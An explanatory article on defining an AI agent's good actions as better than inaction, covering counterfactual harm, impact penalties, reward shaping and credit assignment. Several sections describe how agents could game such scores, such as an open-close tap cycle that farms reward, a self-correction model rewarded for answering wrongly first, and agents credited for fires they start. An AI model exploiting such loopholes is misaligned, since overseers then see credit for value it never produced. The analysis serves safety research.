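# Defining "good" for an AI agent as better than doing nothing

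## What the definition says

Under one common definition, an AI agent's action is good if it leaves things better than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. AI safety researchers use versions of this definition to judge whether a system has helped or harmed, and to discourage systems from damaging their surroundings while pursuing a goal. The comparison predates AI. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On that account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it.

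To apply this definition to a machine, a designer needs a number for how good a course of events is and must specify what counts as "doing nothing". Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, provides the number.

### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. For a household robot, it might include where the furniture is, whether the stove is on, and how much charge the battery holds. In each state the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number for how well things are going at that moment. The designer decides what to reward. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each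 state.

Reward covers only the moment. A cleaning robot that skips its charging stop to finish the hallway collects reward now and stands dead in the hall ten minutes later. For this reason most decisions rest on a value function, which gives how good it is to be in a state, counting what follows from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the line in the same place, with reward as the immediate measure of performance and value as performance in the long run. The usual formula, set out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds up the rewards and counts later ones for less:

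V(s) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and the average runs over whatever chance may do. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that begins with action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With the symbol ∅ for doing nothing, the definition becomes:

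action a is good in state s if Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) > 0

The value of an action and the value of doing nothing both depend on what the agent does afterwards. The simplest assumption is that it does nothing more. The difference between the two values is then the action's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for the gain from taking an action once and then following a fixed policy, compared with following that policy throughout. Here the fixed policy is inaction.

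### A household robot

Suppose a robot is alone in a house and receives one reward per hour, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it does nothing, each reward is 1, and the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10. The robot has three other options.

| Option | Reward, hour by hour | Value | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 | 0 |
| Wash the dishes | 3, 1, 1, … | 12 | +2 |
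| Repair the heating | 3, 3, 3, … | 30 | +20 |
| Boil the wool blankets | −3, 1, 1, … | 6 | −4 |

The dishes and the heating pass, and the blankets fail. The dishes and the heating bring the same reward in the first hour, so only the value function shows how much they differ. The blankets have a positive value, 6, but the robot could have had 10 by standing still. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) says a baseline is needed because good and bad are relative and mean something only in comparison with a reference. Its method scores the imagined effect of an action as the difference above, Q for the action minus Q for inaction.

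Much of reinforcement learning theory measures an agent by its distance from the best possible result, rather than by comparison with inaction. If the best possible result is 30, the dishes fall short by 18, idleness by 20 and the blankets by 24. Those shortfalls don't show that the robot improved the house with the dishes and damaged it with the blankets. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the best-case reference for this reason. They separate beneficial from detrimental agents at what they call baseline value, the value that follows if nobody deploys the agent.

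Their version judges a whole agent rather than a single action, and its "doing nothing" baseline includes whatever people go on doing without the agent. They work out an example on a 48-by-48 grid, where people have already brought the state near a square they like and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. An agent that froze the grid as it found it would get only the 4.1, so it would count as detrimental even though it had moved nothing.

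Because values are averages, an action can also be better than inaction overall and still make some outcomes worse. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival by 30 percentage points, so they count as equally good under the definition. But one in ten patients given the second drug dies from it and would have lived without treatment. The second drug makes up for these deaths by saving more of the patients who would have died. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first drug. Their revised measure still compares an action with a default, but it does so for each patient and gives extra weight to harms.

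### Scoring gains and penalising change

Researchers also use the comparison with inaction to make an agent leave things alone, which is a different job. An impact measure is a penalty on the agent's reward for changing the world relative to a baseline, meaning the state or course of events with which the designer compares the result. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an early version as U = u − μR, where u is the agent's goal, R the penalty for impact, and μ a number that sets how much the penalty matters. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the form that most later work follows:

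total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The deviation measure d gives how far the actual state is from the baseline state, and β is the scale. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, treat baseline, deviation measure and scale as three separate design decisions and note that this formula covers most proposals in the literature. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that in practice the agent also needs a model of the world good enough to predict what its action will change, since one of the two states it compares never occurs.

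Krakovna and colleagues explain the scale β with two tasks. In one, the agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose that the shortcut earns a task reward of 1 and the omelette 20, and that a broken vase and broken eggs each count as a deviation of 5. If β is 1, breaking the vase scores −4 and making the omelette scores +15, so the agent walks around the vase and makes the omelette. It would break the vase if β were below 0.2, and it would not make the omelette if β were above 4. Armstrong and Levinstein also noted that the task reward needs an upper limit, because otherwise a large enough reward will outweigh any amount of impact.

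An action can score well against doing nothing and still draw a large penalty for departing from it. Suppose a designer penalised the household robot by the size of the difference in value, ignoring whether the difference was good or bad. The penalty would be 2 for the dishes, 4 for the blankets and 20 for the heating, so the robot's best action, the heating, would be penalised five times as much as its worst, the blankets. Published measures are less crude. Relative reachability is based on which states the agent can no longer get to, and attainable utility on how well it could still pursue a range of other goals. But the distinction still applies. Marklund and colleagues say that throughout the literature on side effects, the baseline is a reference for measuring impact and restraining behaviour, and performance is a separate matter. An agent with a low impact score can be useless, and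 one with a high score can do a lot of good. Anyone who reads that a system "compares its actions with inaction" should check whether the comparison is used to score the actions or to penalise them.

### Why designers want a baseline

The comparison is appealing because of a difficulty that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) places first in its list of five practical research problems. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so an agent that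 pursues it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. Researchers call such disruptions side effects, meaning changes the agent causes that its task did not call for.

The list of prohibitions also gets longer as the agent gets more capable, because a more powerful system has more ways to do damage. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to the goal, then has to add clauses against imprisoning people or reducing their happiness or free will.

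Both Amodei and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues connect this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969 while using logic to describe what actions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: after painting, an object has the new colour, and after moving, it has the new position. A program with only these rules that paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Writing down every non-effect of every action would fix this, but 50 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 50,000 extra statements. Logicians have since more or less solved the technical problem with formal versions of the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence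 to the contrary.

The logicians' solution does not carry over directly, because a logician wants to state what an action leaves unchanged, while a reward designer wants to state what it *ought* to leave unchanged. But the designer can also replace the endless list of things to leave unchanged with one default, the world as it would have been without the agent. Amodei and colleagues added that side effects look much alike across very different tasks, so a general remedy might transfer from one machine to another. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect human preferences.

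A baseline of inaction also avoids a problem with comparing the present to the past. If the robot were penalized for every difference from the house as it was that morning, it would have a reason to stop a resident from eating the last of the bread. If the designer instead compares the house with how it would be without the robot, the bread is gone in both versions, so the robot is penalized only for its own effects. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the 2018 work, described the baseline in these terms in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She also called the whole programme a minimal form of value alignment, because it is hard to specify everything people want and perhaps easier to capture a rule of thumb such as low impact.

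The robot and its vase came from a thought experiment, but the same difficulty now arises in commercial software. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its assistants should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to limit mistakes in execution. According to a companion text, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in missing details on its own, which is where side effects tend to come from. Research on such agents has mostly used methods other than impact penalties. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mainly studied the side effects of language models during evaluation, for example by having a second model imitate the real tools so that a risky action shows up without doing damage.

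### What the definition leaves open

A designer who accepts this definition still has to decide how the agent should use it. Washing the dishes and repairing the heating both count as good, but the definition does not require the agent to prefer the repair, or to do either.

"Doing nothing" needs a definition. In a toy environment it is a button that has no effect, but Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that it is not so well defined in the real world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping is not passive. What counts as doing nothing also depends on custom. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers a waiter whose customer leaves no tip. The customer has harmed the waiter if tipping is the default, but has only failed to benefit him if nobody expects a tip.

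The comparison also needs a starting point. Suppose the household robot opened a window an hour ago and it has now begun to rain. If inaction is measured from when the robot was switched on, the floor would have stayed dry, so the puddle counts as the robot's doing. If it is measured from the robot's latest action, the window was already open, so the puddle counts as something that would have happened anyway.

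The definition also depends on how difference is measured. Everything an agent does or fails to do physically changes the future, but some changes matter little. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be. Somebody has to choose which features of the world to compare, and that choice can decide the result. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

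Finally, someone has to decide which differences are improvements. Krakovna doubted that any impact measure could be useful without assumptions about what people care about, and cited an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but if it was special in some way, the robot has destroyed something. The two cases differ only in what the owner wants.

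## How the agent uses the comparison

Many agents act the same whether or not the designer subtracts the value of doing nothing. This is true of any maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. In a given state, the value of doing nothing is the same number whatever action the agent is considering, so subtracting it shifts every score equally. The household robot's best option is to repair the heating, whether the designer scores that at 30 or, measured against inaction, at +20. The robot would still repair the heating if the designer wrongly set the baseline at 25 or −1,000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding result for whole policies, which is that a change to the reward that shifts every policy's value by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

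A maximiser told to do better than nothing behaves like any other maximiser, so the modest wording doesn't protect against the risks people fear from one. The baseline affects behaviour only if the designer uses it as a minimum standard, if gains and losses relative to it are weighted differently, or if the agent's own actions can change it.

### A pass mark

Taken literally, the definition makes a gain of +1 as acceptable as a gain of +100. That can be an advantage, since the robot has no reason to disrupt the house for a little more value. But something else then has to determine which acceptable action the robot takes. Suppose the robot's manufacturer earns a commission on detergent, and has built the robot to use as much as it can, provided that the residents end up better off than they would be without the robot. The robot will pick whichever acceptable action uses the most detergent,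 even if the residents gain only +1. Limits that forbid an agent to do worse than a reference policy also leave it free to choose among all the policies that meet them.

An action can also meet a pass mark and still prevent a better one. Suppose the house has one tube of sealant, which hardens within hours of being opened. The robot could use it today to seal a draughty window frame, worth 1. Tomorrow the hot-water tank will start to leak, and using the sealant to save it would be worth 100. Without discounting, the choices compare as follows:

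| What the robot does | Value | Compared with never acting | Compared with waiting today, then acting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals the window today | 1 | +1 | −99 |
| Waits, then saves the tank | 100 | +100 | 0 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | −100 |

"Doing nothing" can mean doing nothing now or never acting at all, and here the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions. Sealing the window is better than never acting, but 99 worse than waiting a day and saving the tank. The 100 from saving the tank is the opportunity cost of sealing the window, meaning the value of the best alternative that the choice rules out. If the designer calculates values on the assumption that the robot does nothing after its present action, the values leave out this opportunity cost, because a robot that will never act again has no use for the sealant. Choosing the highest-scoring action each day doesn't fix this. Sealing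 scores +1 today and waiting scores 0, so the robot uses the sealant on the window.

Comparing with waiting has difficulties too. It requires a forecast of what the robot will do later. If the residents are going to switch it off tonight, the tank is lost anyway and sealing the window was the right thing to do. The comparison can also lead to endless delay. If a job is worth 100 on whatever day the robot does it, doing it today is no better than doing it tomorrow, so it scores 0 and does not pass. The same will be true tomorrow. (With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 90 and doing the job today passes with +10.) The comparison also leaves out the other things the robot could do today. If the tank were leaking now and beyond saving tomorrow, sealing the window would beat waiting by 1, and the robot would again lose the tank. Only a comparison with the best available alternative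 catches every case of this kind, and an agent that always meets that standard is a maximiser.

### Counting losses more heavily than gains

Many people think that doing damage is worse than failing to do good, and a designer might express this by doubling every loss relative to the baseline. This doesn't change the ranking of actions whose outcomes are certain. The boiled blankets go from −4 to −8 and still rank last. The weighting matters when a score combines several outcomes, for instance across possible futures or across people.

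Suppose the robot can bleed the radiators, which is certain to raise the value of the house from 10 to 12, or dismantle the boiler, which raises it to 20 half the time and lowers it to 6 the other half. The boiler has the higher average, 13 against 12. With losses counted double and a baseline of 10, the radiators score +2 and the boiler scores half of +10 plus half of −8, which is +1, so the robot bleeds the radiators. With a baseline of 6, neither option can produce a loss, so the radiators score +6, the boiler scores +7, and the robot dismantles the boiler. Only the baseline changed, so for an agent that counts losses more heavily than gains, a mistake about what would have happened without it can lead to the wrong action.

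*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* goes further and ignores gains, penalizing only actions that leave the surroundings worse than inaction would have. Neither washing the dishes nor repairing the heating is penalized, so the agent's other rewards determine which it does.

### Credit within a team

The comparison with inaction has a long-standing use in which leaving the ranking alone is an advantage. When several agents work together and all receive the same reward, each has trouble telling what its own contribution was. Suppose three robots clean a house and the shared reward is 30. Without the kitchen robot it would have been 28, without the hall robot 18, and without the stairs robot, which kept getting in the way, 32. The shared reward gives all of them 30. The difference reward, which *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable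 Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 1999, gives them +2, +12 and −2:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

The subtracted term does not include the agent's real action, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward (*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, 2020). The agent's best action is therefore the same as under the team's reward, but its learning signal leaves out what the others would have achieved anyway. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to groups of language models by removing one model and keeping the others fixed. Because the property is easy to lose, it requires that the imagined result not depend on what the removed model actually did in that run.

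That requirement covers one action at a time. Over a longer period, an agent's earlier actions affect the situation in which the next comparison starts. In the wildfire benchmark, the researchers compute the difference reward by replaying one step without the water or other suppression the agent applied. Walking towards the fire puts nothing out, but it gets credit for the firefighting that follows because the learning algorithm adds the rewards of later steps to each action's return. This is sensible as long as agents can only fight fires. If they could also start them, and the replay removed only their suppression, they could get credit for putting out fires they had started.

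### The tap

A smaller example shows how this goes wrong and when it does not. A robot stands next to a bathroom tap. If the tap is open and the robot leaves it open for one more step, the room floods, which has a value of −10. Nothing else in the room matters. The robot gets a score for each action and tries to maximize the total.

One way to score an action is to compare the state right after it with the state there would have been if the robot had done nothing. Right after the robot opens a tap, the floor is still dry, as it would have been with the tap closed. Both states are worth 0, so opening the tap scores 0. One step later, closing the tap keeps the floor dry, while doing nothing would cause a flood, so closing it scores +10. The robot can repeat this cycle indefinitely and gain 10 points each time, even though the room ends up unchanged.

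The designer can instead compare whole futures, assuming that the robot does nothing after the action. Opening the tap then scores −10 immediately, because it would lead to a flood. Closing the tap still scores +10, so the cycle scores zero overall. Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts, predictions of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward, to include such delayed effects in an impact penalty.

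| Scoring rule | Opening | Closing | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the states right after the action | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Compare whole futures | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Compare whole futures, count only gains | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The trick works again if only positive scores count, as in a scheme that rewards good deeds and ignores bad ones. If losses count, but for less than gains, the trick still works but gains the robot less. Counting losses double makes the cycle score −10, but it also deters useful work. Suppose the robot opens the tap to fill a kettle, which is worth 3, and then closes it. Opening the tap leads to a full kettle and a flood, which scores −7, and closing it scores +10, so the total is the correct +3. With losses doubled, the total is −14 + 10 = −4, so the robot leaves the kettle empty.

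### Why the gains cancel

The result for whole futures does not depend on the tap example. Suppose the world is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same consequences, and only the final outcome has value. Let V(s) be the value of the final outcome if the agent does nothing from state s on. The agent starts in s₀, its actions take the world through s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and then it stops.

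If the agent skips its first action and does nothing afterwards, the final outcome has the value V(s₀). If it takes the action and then does nothing, the value is V(s₁). The first score is therefore V(s₁) − V(s₀), the next is V(s₂) − V(s₁), and the total is

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(sₙ) − V(sₙ₋₁)] = V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel, which makes the sum telescoping. This leaves the value of what the agent actually brought about minus the value if it had never acted. A robot that maximises this total also handles the sealant correctly, because sealing the window earns 1 in all, while waiting earns 0 today and 100 tomorrow. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists the same condition, that the credits for all the steps add up to the total difference, among the properties that a method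 for dividing credit between steps should have, and calls it efficiency.

Each failure comes from dropping one of the assumptions. If the agent compares only the states right after an action, instead of whole futures, the same situation has two values. An open tap over a dry floor counts as 0 when the robot has just produced that situation and as −10 when it is the alternative to closing the tap. If the agent counts only gains, it leaves out some of the terms that should cancel.

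When outcomes depend on chance, the robot's total score still matches the actual outcome on average, but not in each run. For example, a faulty tap left open might flood the room half the time (−10) and run dry otherwise (0). Opening it scores −5, and if the robot then does nothing, its total stays at −5 whichever happens.

Discounting also spoils the cancellation unless the designer allows for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening and closing the ordinary tap adds up to −10 + 9 = −1. The remedy comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns faster, for example by paying a robot for getting nearer to its goal. Extra rewards can distract an agent from the task, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a particular kind does not. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for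 each move from state s to state s′

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With V as the potential, opening the tap scores 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. Closing it one step later scores +10, which is discounted to 9, so the cycle again totals zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that single steps in a loop can score positively under this formula, although no policy gains by going round it. The designer can revise the potentials while the agent is learning, as long as each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. If an open tap counted as −10 on arrival and −12 on departure, every cycle would again have a positive total.

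The sum of shaping rewards telescopes too. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that after T steps they add up to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). The agent doesn't control the starting state, and the first term shrinks to zero over an endless run. For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in every final state, because otherwise the agent could gain reward by stopping in a promising state without finishing the task. In the comparison with inaction, by contrast, the designer wants to reward the value of the final state.

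### Baselines the agent can make worse

Rewards for improvement often use a baseline measured at a particular time, without penalizing the agent for what it did to the baseline beforehand. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from AI. The researchers wanted a model that answers a question, then reviews and corrects its answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to give its best answer first and change almost nothing. So they added a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers and α is ideally above 1.

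Suppose a right answer earns 1 and α is 2. Two right answers earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. For any α above 1, the formula as written gives a higher reward for getting the first answer wrong on purpose and the second one right. The method also penalizes the model for straying from the original model's answers, and an earlier training stage keeps the first answers especially close to them. The reported results show little sign of deliberate failure. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on the first answer and from 41.4% to 64.4% on the second. On a programming test, accuracy on the second answer rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while accuracy on the first fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a drop too small to be much evidence either way.

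A paper mill in Maine exploited its baseline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). New England's grid operator was paying large customers to use less power at times of high demand, and measured each customer's reduction against its consumption over five initial days. The Rumford Paper Company usually generated nearly all its own electricity. In July 2007, on an energy consultant's advice, it cut its generator's output by 30 to 40 megawatts during those five days and bought power from the grid instead, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then returned to normal generation and claimed the difference as a reduction on every working day until early February 2008. The baseline hardly changed in that time because it excluded days on which the grid operator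 accepted the company's offer to use less power.

Consumers paid $3,336,964.63 for reductions that never took place, and $2,836,419.08 of that went to the mill. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to repay the money and pay a $10 million penalty, but FERC settled for about $3 million in all because Rumford was bankrupt. The five days of buying power correspond to opening the tap, and the programme scored them as 0.

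Carbon credits led to a case even closer to the tap example. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant, and under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, destroying one tonne of it counted as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, so a plant could profit by producing extra waste and burning it. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes two Russian projects that dropped their accounting safeguards against this in June 2011. Their output of waste gas jumped to unprecedented levels in the same quarter. Across all the Russian plants involved, the paper estimates the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. The plants were mostly producing more waste per tonne of product, so higher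 sales do not explain the rise. At one plant, waste of another gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Evidence from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a larger scheme for developing countries, is more mixed. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants there produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, agree that plants had an opportunity to inflate their baselines, since the regulators announced the programme in 2003 and set baselines using emissions up to 2004. But the regulators also used each plant's lowest recorded waste rate, capped it at 3%, and held the baseline constant while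 the industry grew. In the middle scenario for 12 projects, plants received credit for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted anyway, and no credit for 5,941 tonnes that they did prevent, so the two errors almost cancel. The estimate depends heavily on what the plants would have done without the scheme, which nobody observed. The other scenarios range from 7,977 tonnes of net over-crediting to 34,000 tonnes of net under-crediting.

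*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) describes a problem that a strict baseline would not solve, because the regulator already knows the true baseline and pays anyway. Suppose a company could build a plant that emits 100 tonnes, or 10 with a filter, and that its next best project would emit 5. The plant is profitable only with credits. Once it exists, the company will fit the filter if the regulator issues credits for 90 tonnes. Otherwise, the plant will emit 100. Issuing the credits is better than doing nothing, so the regulator does. The company foresees this and builds the plant, so emissions are 10 tonnes instead of 5. The regulator has applied the definition of a good action correctly, but the company built the plant only because it expected the regulator to pay.

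Calel argues that repeating the game would not help, because the company does best by building every time. In Calel's view, the regulator has to be able to commit in advance to withholding credits. The Clean Development Mechanism made one such commitment. According to Munnings and colleagues, its rules excluded refrigerant plants that had not operated for at least three years of the baseline period, so nobody could build a new one to collect HFC-23 credits. The plants that qualified could still decide how much to produce, and Schneider found that the scheme's rules appeared to be the main influence on that decision.

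## What counts as doing nothing

In the example of the tap and the sealant, "doing nothing" was easy to define because the robot could stand still and nobody was relying on it. But people do rely on most machines, and many machines are partway through a task when their actions have to be compared with doing nothing.

Suppose an elderly woman, Ada, takes a tablet at eight every evening. A neighbour brought it for years, but stopped coming when Ada's family bought a household robot and gave it the job. Tonight the robot finishes the vacuuming first and brings the tablet late. An evening is worth 10 if the tablet comes on time, 7 if it comes late and 0 if it doesn't come. Whether the robot did better than doing nothing depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing.

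| Meaning of "doing nothing" | What would have happened | Value | Late tablet by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever switched the robot on | The neighbour still comes, but forgets one evening in ten | 9 | −2 |
| The robot stands still all evening | Ada waits for it and gets no tablet | 0 | +7 |
| The robot loses power on the stairs with the tablet in its gripper | Ada gets no tablet and has a heavy machine in her way | −5 | +12 |
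| The robot is absent from the house tonight | Ada notices and phones the neighbour, who comes very late | 6 | +1 |
| The robot follows a fallback that its designer wrote | It phones the neighbour at once, who comes a little late | 8 | −1 |

Bringing the tablet late is good under three of these meanings and bad under the other two. The robot doesn't help Ada whether it stands in the hall or is missing from the house, but the two evenings differ by 6 points because, when the robot is there with its light on, she expects it to bring the tablet and doesn't phone anyone.

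### How designers compute it

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on, and they needed a probability for each way that world might go. They proposed sending the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is then the probability of each future given that the gas blocked the signal. The chance of blocking can be one in a million, since a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

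A world where the AI fails to start is a difficult baseline because the engineers will probably try again. If they succeed ten minutes later, the world "without" the AI contains the same AI doing much the same work ten minutes late, so hardly anything it does will count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein saw that people would retry, and suggested adapting other methods to make the AI leave those attempts out of its calculation.

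They also worried that news of a working AI could alone change the world, for instance by influencing economic policy or later AI research. So they recommended a sealed box, meant to hide from people whether the AI is running, so that any visible impact would come from the AI's decisions and not its existence. Ada's robot couldn't do its job in such a box, because the neighbour stopped coming when she heard that the robot worked.

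A null action is simpler to compute. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent has a special action, the no-op, with the same effect as being off for one time step. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string. The designer uses a model of the environment to predict what follows the null action. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model because their environments were small simulated grids, but nobody has a perfect model of a house. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the null action still differs from one that was never deployed, because its presence alone can affect its surroundings. To model shutting down midway, the designer does the same calculation but starts the no-ops from the state the agent has reached. The result therefore depends on when the inaction starts.

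Marklund and colleagues define doing nothing as not deploying the agent, rather than as a null action the agent takes. In reinforcement learning, an environment can be described by one table per action, giving the probability of each next state from each state. They add one more table for the case in which no agent is deployed. In their grid example, people move the state one step closer to the square they like with probability 0.8 at each step, and otherwise leave it where it is. In a second example, from the building game Minecraft, a human player has spent a long time on a city and would go on building without the AI, so the baseline includes buildings that do not exist yet.

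To fill in the extra table, the designer has to know what people would do on their own. Marklund and colleagues treat the table as uncertain because the designer may not know the facts or may not have time to write them out in code. In Ada's case, the entry for tonight depends on whether she would think of phoning the neighbour.

Researchers who score game-playing systems often use another zero point, a player that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 scale that puts the random player at 0 and a human at 1. In Minecraft, a random agent would wander and change almost nothing, so it would score just below the no-agent value. Marklund and colleagues reject the random agent as a general reference because random actions can wreck other environments.

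### When doing nothing causes a crash

Taking no action is safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous for a machine that has to keep something under control, as Lindner and colleagues note with the example of a car on a highway. A car doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in a bend with a radius of 500 metres might have 85 centimetres to spare on either side of its lane. Without steering, it would leave the lane after about 29 metres, or one second. A legged robot at the top of a half-metre jump has about a third of a second to get its feet under it before it lands, so cutting its power at that moment would be very destructive.

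The harm from a bad baseline depends on how the agent uses the comparison. Suppose doing nothing means letting go of the wheel and crashing, which scores −1,000, while scraping along the guard rail scores −50. "Better than doing nothing" is then a nearly useless pass mark, since scraping the rail beats the baseline by 950. If the designer instead penalises the agent for how far it departs from the baseline, ordinary driving is a departure of 1,000, so an agent that earns 10 for arriving has a reason to let go of the wheel. Penalising only losses avoids this, because a car on the road has lost nothing compared with a crashed one.

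Counting inaction from the start of the journey, when the car was still parked, avoids the problem if the agent drove the whole way. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails when the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, because the car is already moving in the agent's starting state.

### The spilled coffee

Krakovna and colleagues found a less obvious failure in the method they recommend, which compares each action with skipping only that action. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder, so the method doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it itself.

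The size of the effect follows from the formula, which compares two inaction rollouts, one starting just after the agent's action and one starting in place of it. It compares them moment by moment and gives later moments less weight. Suppose the car makes ten decisions per second, it crashes one second after the steering stops, and each moment has 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Taking the bend fast saves time worth 3 and spills the coffee, which the designer wants to count as a loss of 20.

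In the future without the fast turn, the coffee stays in the cup for ten time steps and then the car crashes. Those ten steps carry 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of the total weight, or 9.6%. After the crash the coffee is on the floor in both futures, so the difference is zero. The spill therefore counts for 9.6% of 20, or about 1.9.

| Reference for the comparison | Penalty for the spill | Fast bend, in total | Smooth bend |
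|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, only the final outcome counts | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Doing nothing, moment by moment | 1.9 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Following the road | 20 | −17 | 0 |

With either version of doing nothing, the agent takes the bend fast. Giving more weight to the distant future makes the problem worse. At a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the penalty for the spill is only 0.2, because nearly all the weight falls after the crash. The penalties for more serious losses shrink too, so a passenger's broken wrist that ought to count as 200 would count as 19.

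An agent that simply maximises value doesn't have this problem. A badly chosen baseline shifts all its scores equally, so it still prefers the smooth bend.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the specific task. A surgical robot and a crane with a load in the air would each need their own. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a known safe policy, but say that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. In 2021 they called finding a suitable default an open problem that researchers had to solve before using impact penalties for continuous control. A designer could also train a plain, cautious driving policy to serve as the default, but then the agent wouldn't be penalized for sharing that policy's bad habits, such as tailgating.

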